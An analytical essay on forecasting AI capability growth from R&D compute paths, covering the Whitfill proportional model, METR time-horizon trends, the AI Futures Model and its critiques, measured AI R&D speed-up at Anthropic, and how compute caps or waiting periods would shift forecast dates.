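The lead-time argument is the reason to expect slower growth. Spending that rises from $15 billion in 2025 to $1 trillion in 2035 grows about 1.5-fold a year on average, and if chips also provide 30% more compute per dollar each year, compute doubles annually. Applying one developer's path to the whole world is a rough approximation. The power requirement, about 180 gigawatts in 2031 from the same starting point, is at least reasonable given that McKinsey projects demand of 156 gigawatts by 2030.

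In the investment bust scenario, existing orders sustain growth through 2027. Spending then halves and stays there, while better chips increase the compute each dollar buys by 30% a year. Epoch AI's conservative scenario and the 2028 market correction in Slow Burn are precedents for a reversal, but the size of the fall is an assumption. Total capacity still grows more than eightfold, because even reduced spending adds chips every year.

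Under the policy cap, governments hold the computing capacity added each year at its 2028 level from 2029 onwards. Both the date and the level are assumptions. If governments capped spending rather than capacity, better chips would raise the 2031 total from 17.5 to about 26.

The four paths differ little at first. At the end of 2027, the total is 2.2 under slower growth and 2.5 under the other three. At the end of 2028, the highest total is still less than twice the lowest. By the end of 2031, the highest total is more than 11 times the lowest.

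## Turning a compute path into a capability forecast

In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues published a response model that converts an R&D compute path into a time-horizon path. They also built a web app that does this for any compute path a user enters, in computing operations or 2025 dollars. For paths in dollars, the app assumes that chips keep improving at their 2018–2025 rate.

The main result is that the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of R&D compute, so if compute growth halves, time horizon growth halves too. This result depends on several assumptions, and newer evidence bears on most of them.

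### The derivation

Let *Y* be the time horizon at 50% reliability, *C* the compute used for training, *E* the compute used for experiments, and *A* the multiplier from algorithmic progress. The model begins by assuming that effective compute, *A* × *C*, determines the time horizon:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

*F* can be any smooth function. When two quantities multiply, their compounding growth rates add, so this equation implies:

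growth of *Y* = *γ* × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

The slope *γ* is the percentage increase in the time horizon when effective compute rises by 1%.

The next equation explains where algorithmic progress comes from. Whitfill and colleagues borrow it from a standard economic model of research:

growth of *A* ∝ *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

More experiments speed up progress, and past progress slows it down, because the easy ideas go first. If *E* stayed constant, *A* would grow more and more slowly. If *E* grows steadily, the growth of *A* settles at the rate that keeps the fraction constant. The top of the fraction grows at *λ* times the growth of *E*, and the bottom grows at *β* times the growth of *A*. Setting these equal gives:

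growth of *A* = (*λ*/*β*) × growth of *E*

Compute has grown so fast that any departure from this rate would halve within months, so the model leaves out the adjustment period. It also leaves out the time developers need to train an AI system after they get the compute.

Finally, the model assumes that training and experiments each take a constant share of R&D compute. Both then grow at the same rate as the total, and the equations combine into one:

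growth of *Y* = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of R&D compute

This relationship is proportional only if *γ* is constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer from the historical record that *γ* is constant. Both the time horizon and R&D compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which is possible under the equation only if *γ* was also constant. *F* must then be a power law, with *Y* proportional to (*A* × *C*)^*γ*.

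They estimate *γ* at about 0.454 and cite an earlier estimate of 0.95 for *λ*/*β* at OpenAI. Together, these figures imply that the time horizon should grow 0.89 times as fast as R&D compute. In OpenAI's actual record, the two grew at nearly the same rate, a ratio of about 1. The forecasts use the observed ratio:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

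Suppose that R&D compute grows fourfold a year, or two doublings, while the time horizon doubles every 7 months. If compute growth slows by half, to one doubling a year, the time horizon also doubles half as often, every 14 months. Going from two-hour tasks to 32-hour tasks requires four doublings, which would then take 56 months instead of 28.

### The projection under OpenAI's spending plan

Whitfill and colleagues estimated the ratio from OpenAI alone, because it had the most data on both quantities. They compiled its R&D spending from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then converted dollars into computing operations. This required them to guess which chips OpenAI used and what it paid for them.

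The projected compute path is based on OpenAI's own spending forecasts to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. After 2030, the projection keeps compute growing at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the historical trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
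| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |

The delays grow with task length because the trend reaches longer tasks later, so more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. If the growth rate halves on a certain date, the remaining time to each milestone doubles. A milestone that was one year away on that date arrives one year late, and one that was three years away arrives three years late.

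Requiring higher reliability also makes the forecast date later. The tasks that AI systems complete 80% of the time are shorter than those they complete half the time. The 80% time horizon therefore reaches any given length later than the 50% time horizon, even though METR finds that both grow at similar rates.

OpenAI has since raised its projection for compute spending by 2030 from $600 billion to $750 billion, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. In *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, Stan (2026) reports that a July 2026 presentation gives a figure of $856 billion.

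The effect on the forecast depends on when OpenAI spends the extra money, because the model responds to growth rather than the total. If spending were 43% higher in every year, the time horizon would be about 43% longer, which is half a doubling. Each milestone would then arrive about four months earlier at a 7-month doubling time, or seven months earlier at a 14-month one. If most of the increase came in 2029 and 2030, compute growth would slow down less and the long delays would shrink by much more.

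### Testing whether the slope is constant

To test whether *γ* is constant, Whitfill and colleagues needed models that differ in compute but not in algorithms. They used two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because each comes in several sizes built by nearly the same method. If *γ* is constant, time horizon plotted against training compute should be a straight line on logarithmic scales.

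Most of the time horizons were inferred from scores on other benchmarks. Llama models were also tested directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually tests models. This gave 30 data points across several combinations of model family and benchmark. The regression fits one slope to all of them but gives each combination its own starting level. That slope explains 90.6% of the variation within the combinations (an R-squared of 0.906).

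The points level off somewhat at the largest sizes. Whitfill and colleagues suggest this is partly because Meta trained its 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter models on the same amount of text. A larger model needs more text to use its compute well, so the largest Llama model got less out of its compute than it could have. When they replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training performance, the R-squared rose to 0.949.

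They call the evidence "broadly consistent with the theory" but not decisive, since it comes from only two families and still shows some levelling off. The test also covers only half of the theory, namely how the time horizon responds to compute when algorithms stay the same. It cannot show whether compute drives algorithmic progress, which the model also requires.

If the levelling off is real, the delays could be much longer. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve whose slope falls as compute rises, which improved the R-squared to 0.972. With that curve, one-week tasks are forecast to arrive 7 years late instead of 2. A falling slope means that each doubling of the time horizon takes more compute than the last, so more of the horizon's growth happens after compute growth slows. A rising slope would shorten the delays.

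The slope can also vary because of how the time horizon measures difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

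METR's estimates rose from about 4 minutes for the 2023 versions of GPT-4 to about an hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025. Much of that growth was in the easy range, so a forecast that extends the historical trend to longer tasks would exaggerate later progress. Comparisons among newer systems are unaffected because those systems are all above 30 minutes.

### Separating compute from algorithmic progress

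Training compute, experimental compute and algorithms all improved together from 2019 to 2025, so we cannot tell from the trend alone how much each contributed. A 7-month doubling time means that the time horizon grows 3.3-fold a year. With a slope of 0.454, effective compute must grow 13.7-fold a year to produce that trend. Whitfill and colleagues attribute about 3.5-fold to algorithmic progress, which leaves about 3.9-fold for training compute. But the same growth in training compute would produce the same trend with a slope of 0.88 and no algorithmic progress.

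Only comparisons that hold algorithms fixed, such as the Llama and Qwen test, can distinguish these explanations. The 3.5-fold estimate relies on that small test, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar approach and finds a gain of 5-fold a year (2 to 10) with the slope from Meta's first LLaMA family and 4-fold (1 to 10) with the slope from LLaMA 2.

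Even a precise estimate of past algorithmic progress would not show what caused it. If researchers found improvements at a steady rate regardless of compute, halving the growth of training compute from 3.9-fold to 2-fold a year would still leave algorithms improving 3.5-fold a year. The doubling time would then rise from 7 months to about 9.5. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute growth, the doubling time would rise to 14 months. The 2019–2025 data fit both possibilities equally well, because compute growth never slowed enough to test them.

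Experiments on older methods provide some evidence that algorithmic progress depends on compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed newer techniques from a small model, one at a time and together, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Together, all the techniques they tested improved efficiency less than 10-fold.

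Most of the remaining gain came from improvements whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. The largest was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to Transformers, the type behind current language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold reduction in compute from the switch to early Transformers.

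Another such improvement was the 2022 discovery that developers should increase training data as fast as model size. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it produced a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 scale. Including other techniques, they account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, and these two changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a long way from small experiments. Their biggest model had 29 million parameters, and they extended the results to training runs of about 10²² operations. They warn that the totals are sensitive to how well LSTMs scale, which few researchers have studied. Their data also end in 2023, before developers made heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers. The direction of the result is more certain than the 88% figure, because the gap between LSTMs and Transformers widened within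 the range they tested.

This supports the claim that slower compute growth would slow algorithmic progress, but for a different reason. In the 2025 model, compute matters because developers use it for experiments, whereas in the account by Gundlach and colleagues it matters because some improvements help only in large training runs. The two explanations would give different forecasts for a developer that kept buying compute for experiments but stopped enlarging its training runs. Researchers might also miss some improvements because they look unimpressive or even harmful at small scale.

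The same experiments are evidence about whether *γ* will remain constant. Transformers with and without the techniques introduced after 2017 improved with compute at almost the same rate, which fits the similar slopes of Llama and Qwen, but LSTMs improved more slowly. A new design that used compute better than Transformers could therefore raise *γ*, and forecasters could not predict the increase from data on existing models.

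A measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers that use mixture-of-experts, a technique in which only part of the network processes each word. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year because the training runs get larger. Compared with ordinary Transformers, it stays at twofold. A forecaster who measured the gain against LSTMs and then added compute growth separately would count part of the effect of compute twice.

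### Research staff and help from AI

The basic model has no term for research staff. It assumes that only compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress, so in the model neither more researchers nor AI systems doing research would speed it up. Whitfill and colleagues tested the effect of adding human researchers, using an estimate that gives labour about two-thirds of the weight in producing algorithmic progress and compute one-third. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. If that continued while compute growth halved, time horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

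The difference is small because staff numbers have grown much more slowly than compute. The difference would matter more in a severe slowdown. In the basic model, the time horizon stops growing when compute does. With staff included, halving compute growth removes 45% of time horizon growth, so stopping it would remove 90%, and the remaining 10% would continue for as long as the company kept hiring at the same pace.

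AI systems that do research could change the result far more. If their work made effective research labour grow tenfold a year while R&D compute grew 3.3-fold, then with the same weights, halving compute growth would reduce time horizon growth by only about a quarter. This calculation treats AI labour as independent of compute, although AI systems need compute to run.

There is now evidence of such a speed-up at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal information to which Anthropic gave it access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the main finding, that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders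 cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the result rules out the strongest version of the view that compute limits research. If experiments had been the only constraint, extra labour could not have doubled the pace. But Davidson still thinks it plausible that compute will become the limit later, or that much algorithmic progress depends on larger training runs. The same result could appear in 2026 even if research runs short of compute in 2028.

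Companies also have practical reasons to separate the effect of AI from the effect of compute. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that, to meet it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI and not from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has.

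The basic model also assumes that training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute, which could prove false even if AI played no part. Whitfill and colleagues show that the shares could change without affecting the result if training and experiments used nearly equal amounts of compute. In their forecast with a falling slope, however, they assume that training uses only a tenth of the total. At that share, if training compute grew fivefold a year and experimental compute threefold, the time horizon would grow about 18% faster than the formula predicts. Developers could therefore offset part of a slowdown by shifting compute from experiments to training, at least until they had few experiments left to cut.

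### The faster trend of 2026

The 2025 forecast starts from a doubling time of about 7 months. In January 2026, METR (2026) published revised estimates after expanding its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubling the number that take people at least 8 hours.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
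| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR rounds the 196 days to 7 months. Part of the faster recent growth comes from the new tasks, which lowered the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. On the old tasks, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest, but ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about human times changes the doubling time by less than 10%.

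The new figures soon affected other forecasts. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had put the current doubling time at 5.5 months. In April, Kokotajlo lowered this estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, partly because of METR's revision and partly because newer systems had stayed on the faster trend.

METR updated its measurements again in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year.

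METR estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2.3 hours on the old tasks and 3.6 hours on the new ones. With a 7-month doubling time, reaching 40 hours from there would have taken another 24 to 29 months (August 2027 to January 2028), but it actually took about 15 months.

Compute has not accelerated to match the faster trend, which undermines the 2025 model's calibration. OpenAI's compute spending tripled in 2026. If chips also became 30% more cost-effective and the R&D share stayed the same, its R&D compute grew 3.9-fold. With the old ratio of about 1, the time horizon should have grown by about the same factor. Tenfold growth implies a ratio of about 1.7, or 1.4 using Anthropic's fourfold growth in spending.

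The time horizon's growth rate could still be proportional to that of compute, at the higher ratio. Halving compute growth would then lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to 7.2. But the original argument for a constant slope was that both had grown at constant rates, and the time horizon no longer does. If *γ* is still 0.454, effective compute must grow about 160-fold a year for the time horizon to grow tenfold a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the long-run trend for frontier language models, algorithmic progress would have to contribute a factor of about 32 a year, nine times the 2025 estimate.

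The change could come from reinforcement learning or from AI's help with research, and gains from either need not slow in proportion to compute. The higher ratio would then overstate how much compute matters. It would also overstate later growth if the gains from reinforcement learning were temporary.

The choice of ratio makes a large difference to the forecast over five years. The table below applies both ratios to the four illustrative compute paths. Each forecast starts from a time horizon of one 40-hour week at the end of 2026 and counts 50 working weeks in a year.

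| Path | Growth in R&D compute by end of 2031 | Time horizon with the 2018–2025 ratio (1) | Time horizon with the 2026 ratio (1.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued growth | 98-fold | 2 years | 49 years |
| Slower growth | 38-fold | 38 weeks | 10 years |
| Policy cap | 17.5-fold | 17.5 weeks | 2.6 years |
| Investment bust | 8.5-fold | 8.5 weeks | 38 weeks |

The largest figures reflect rapid growth rather than task lengths METR could test, since nobody can time a person on a 49-year task. Under continued growth, switching from the older ratio to the newer one makes the time horizon 25 times longer. The gap between the highest and lowest compute paths is 11.5-fold with the older ratio, less than half the gap with the newer one. An investment bust with the newer ratio gives the same 38-week time horizon as slower growth with the older one.

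## How far AI forecasting models disagree on the same compute path

The proportional model is only one response model. To estimate model uncertainty as climate scientists do, forecasters would need to run several such models on the same compute path.

Published forecasts rarely allow a comparison on the same compute path, because each one comes with its own. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model originally predicted artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost everything people can, in 2040. GATE, a model from Epoch AI, gives 2034. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that compute and algorithms both advanced faster than the Full Takeoff Model assumed. With newer data, that model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Updating the data therefore changed its forecast by more than the six years that originally separated the two models.

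### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Its AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, simulates the leading AI developer. Its main inputs are projections of the developer's compute and research staff. The simulation then repeats four steps:

1. AI systems and human programmers write the code for experiments. Better AI speeds up this work, but the supply of compute for experiments limits how much the extra speed helps.
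2. The value of each experiment depends on "research taste", which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. AI systems gradually acquire this skill too.
3. The experiments make software more efficient, with diminishing returns.
4. More efficient software raises effective compute, which determines how good AI systems are at coding and research.

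A version from August 2026 also simulates training runs, because developers must train a new system before they benefit from most software improvements. This makes very fast progress less likely.

The model's first milestone is full automation of coding, when the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools. The next is a superhuman AI researcher, which can do all AI research without people. Predicting when the first milestone will arrive requires an estimate of how much effective compute it takes. The December version extrapolated METR's time horizon and relied on a very uncertain guess about what horizon would be enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, asked whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough, or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years.

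In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives. One extrapolates the leading company's revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. A simplified version of the second assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months, and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

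Even the current uplift is disputed. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April survey. With Kokotajlo's other two estimates unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 would move the date to spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 to autumn 2027.

### Which assumptions matter most

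The project's comparison of its 2025 models gives some idea of which assumptions matter most. With median parameters, the model behind *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder (a slightly stronger milestone than full coding automation) in January 2027, while the December model predicted one in December 2031. The project attributes the five-year difference to four changes.

| Change to the model | Approximate effect |
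|---|---|
| Partial automation speeds up research less | 2 years later |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year later |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year later |
| Compute for experiments limits progress | 1 year later |

Only the change in projected compute and staff is a difference in scenario. The other four years of difference between the forecasts come from the models' different assumptions about how AI progress works, although the same group built both models.

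The shape of the time-horizon trend matters as much as all these changes combined. By default, the December model assumes superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less effort than the one before. When Kokotajlo replaced this with a plain exponential and kept the other parameters fixed, the projected date for full coding automation became five years later, 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months, the exponential version's projected date was 2030.

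The model's developers also disagree about the parameters. Their August forecasts for full coding automation combine the model's output with personal judgement:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

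The three forecasters use the same model, but their medians are 26 months apart. They agree fairly closely on the earliest plausible date and hardly at all on the latest.

The pace of progress after full automation is also uncertain. If only research taste is improving, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed takes 20% longer than the last in the December model's median case. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. Progress can therefore accelerate without more compute in one simulation but not in another with the same compute path.

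### titotal's critique of the earlier model

In June 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of its main criticisms concerned the *AI 2027* model's superexponential curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes about 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite period, about ten times as long as the first doubling. As a result, the predicted date depends surprisingly little on how capable AI systems are at the start.

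Suppose that the time horizon has to grow 1,000-fold and the first doubling takes 5 months. With superexponential growth, this takes just under 33 months. Starting from a horizon a million times shorter would add only about 15 months, compared with more than eight years under ordinary exponential growth. titotal argued that the assumption of superexponential growth was powerful but had not been justified, and that the superexponential curve fitted METR's past measurements poorly.

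The forecasters accepted some of the criticisms but kept the superexponential curve. Their main argument for it, given in a December 2025 post, is that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the time horizon must at some point go to infinity, which an exponential never does. This is a reasonable argument that the trend will eventually bend upward, but it does not show when the bend begins or how sharp it is, and the date depends on both.

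The December post also corrects other errors in the earlier model. The earlier model ignored diminishing returns to software research, so a lasting doubling of research effort would have doubled the pace of progress forever. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. These corrections help explain why partial automation has a smaller effect in the new model. Users of the new model can also choose an exponential trend or a slower one.

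### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 tested the newer model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing data on models, compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main published evidence is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese report on the findings, says that Anthropic's score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterwards. This is a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

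Different ways of analysing the benchmarks put the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If so, AI alone raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier level, because 80% of the 0.9 increase is roughly 0.7.

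Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, compared this with their own forecasts from less than three months before. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had also recently estimated that by July progress was at about three-quarters of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. But METR's figures implied that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of that scenario.

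A single surprise is limited evidence against a model, especially when the measurement is so uncertain. If the total speed-up were 1.4 and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution would be about 1.3, which Mowshowitz notes is the top of the range that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year. METR also relied on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so readers cannot settle the matter from the benchmark scores alone.

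The measured speed-up is also not a direct measure of how much AI helps researchers. Cotra estimates that AI makes them about ten times faster. Algorithmic progress is only part of total progress, so doubling the total without extra compute growth requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must increase by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra then adds an allowance for ideas becoming harder to find.

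This calculation is itself a small response model. If labour instead had two-thirds of the weight, as in Whitfill and colleagues' staffing calculation, the required increase before the allowance would be only about three- to fivefold. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12, but this may be too optimistic.

### Six dates for a superhuman AI researcher

Lifland and colleagues responded to METR's report with several new forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher. All assume that developers do not deliberately slow down, so together they form a small ensemble for one broad scenario.

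| Method | How it works | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only the simulations that match METR's estimate of AI's effect | February 2027 |
| Research taste | Extends the recent pace of progress in a straight line until AI matches the best human researchers | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Extends the growing effect that each extra point on the capabilities index has on research speed | July or December 2027 |
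| Automation levels | Extends Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Assumes that software improvements alone can sustain accelerating progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Extends the speed-up that researchers report as an exponential | Mid-2028 |

Two of the methods each give two dates because the forecasters tried different assumptions. The research-taste date depends on whether the calculation includes uncertainty about the parameters. The index-point date is December if the reported history of uplift is accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago.

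The filtered model gives the earliest date partly because it allows for further automation, which several of the simpler extrapolations leave out. Filtering runs many simulations and discards those that conflict with a new observation. Even in Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4% of the simulations were above the observed speed-up, so the result depends on a small and unusual part of the original forecast. If the model failed because of its structure, filtering may select strange parameter values that compensate for the fault. The date moves later when the forecasters also require a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because AI's contribution then grows more slowly than in simulations that match only the November figure.

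The dates run from February 2027 to mid-2028, a range of about 16 months. The standard deviation, a rough measure of model uncertainty, is about 5 months if we take the midpoint where a method has two dates and leave out Davidson's imprecise date. The methods do not use exactly the same compute path, since some extend recent trends without stating one.

In *AI Takeoff*, the LessWrong user ronbodkin (2026) offers a cleaner comparison by building a variant of the AI Futures Model in which compute grows by a fixed 180% a year (2.8-fold). The variant separates two kinds of research taste. One is judging whether a small experiment's result will hold at large scale, which researchers can check fairly easily. The other is judging whether better test scores will make a model more useful in practice, which is much harder to check.

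If AI systems improve slowly at the harder kind, ronbodkin's model predicts AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks in February 2029. If they improve at both kinds equally fast, as the AI Futures Model assumes, the date is June 2027. Changing this one assumption moves the forecast by 20 months on the same compute path, which is more than the range of the November ensemble.

### How much the scenario changes the date

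The same family of models can also be used to estimate the effect of changing the scenario. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, which includes experiments, training more capable systems, and AI work that supports either. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly accelerates its own improvement, by about a year.

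In their example, a company cuts this category from 64% of its compute to 15%, a 4.3-fold reduction. As a rough check, the proportional model implies that, once algorithmic progress has adjusted, such a cut delays each milestone by the time compute takes to grow back. If R&D compute grows 3.9-fold a year, as estimated for OpenAI in 2026, the delay is about 13 months. The agreement is encouraging but could be partly coincidental, because the proportional model leaves out AI's help with research.

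Anthropic's own delay has far less effect. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect.

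The two policies differ so much because the cap reduces research compute every month, while researchers can keep running experiments with help from existing AI systems during the six-week training delay. When training begins, it can use the better methods they have found, which make up for most of the lost time.

Waiting periods fall between these two cases. Under Amodei's proposal, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model for AI research until 60 to 90 days after training it. Lifland estimates that this would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying would delay the first by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4, if the company kept to it throughout.

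In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same project's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because the rule applies to each new model. It is still fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

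Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses a separate economic model and also finds that the delay depends on where the compute comes from. Giving more compute to safety research delays new capabilities if the developer takes it from capabilities research, but not if the developer takes it from customers. This follows from the model's assumption that only capabilities research advances the frontier, which would be less accurate if developers learned a lot from serving customers.

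Whether scenarios or models matter more therefore depends on which scenarios a forecaster compares. Two equally weighted scenarios that differ by a year, such as no cap and a 15% cap, have a standard deviation of 6 months, close to the 5 months among the November methods. Replacing the cap with Anthropic's training delay reduces the standard deviation between scenarios to about a day. The 5-month figure for model uncertainty is also almost certainly too small.

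### Why related models understate the uncertainty

The spread among several models reveals only the errors they do not share. Suppose that each method's date contains an error common to all the methods, with variance σ_c², and a separate error of its own, with variance σ_s². If these errors are independent, the uncertainty in any one date is:

total variance = σ_c² + σ_s²

The variance across the methods estimates only the variance of their separate errors, σ_s², because a common error moves every date in the same direction. If the separate errors have a standard deviation of 5 months and the common error has one of 10, the total error has a standard deviation of about 11 months, more than twice the spread across the methods.

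Climate scientists have measured the effect of this kind of dependence. *On the Effective Number of Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler, 2011) compared the errors of 24 models in simulating twentieth-century climate. Because many of the errors were similar, the 24 models contained about as much information as eight or nine independent ones. Some models shared code or came from the same research centre, but the paper also found similarities between models from different centres.

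The November methods are probably much more closely related than the climate models. One small team selected and ran them, and several use Anthropic's data or METR's estimate for the company. If the actual speed-up was 1.4 instead of 1.9, several of the forecast dates would be later. The labour-uplift and automation forecasts also both depend on reports from inside the company, so both would be affected if its staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

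The August update contains a real example of misleading agreement. The time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates for full coding automation, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But Kokotajlo had chosen the parameters for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views. The methods also fed into the same model of AI research. Less than three months later, METR reported a speed-up that was very unlikely under this model.

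The resulting change in the forecasts roughly indicates the size of the shared error. In August, Kokotajlo estimated a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. In November, every forecaster on the team expected one in 2027. The most optimistic member's forecast had moved by about a year or more, at least twice the standard deviation across the November methods. Some of this movement was a legitimate response to new evidence, but a realistic estimate of the uncertainty in August should have allowed for it.

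Separate teams are not fully independent when they respond to the same evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes several forecasters outside the project who revised their views after METR's report. If these forecasters later agreed, it would be partly because they had all responded to that report.

### What a coordinated comparison would require

A comparison like CMIP would begin with numerical paths for the leading developer's R&D compute, such as versions of the four illustrative paths to 2031. Each path would also need to specify how much compute goes to training and experiments. The organisers would have to decide whether to fix research staff as well, since the AI Futures Model needs a staffing projection and the basic proportional model does not. Teams whose models calculate investment would need to replace that calculation with the common path.

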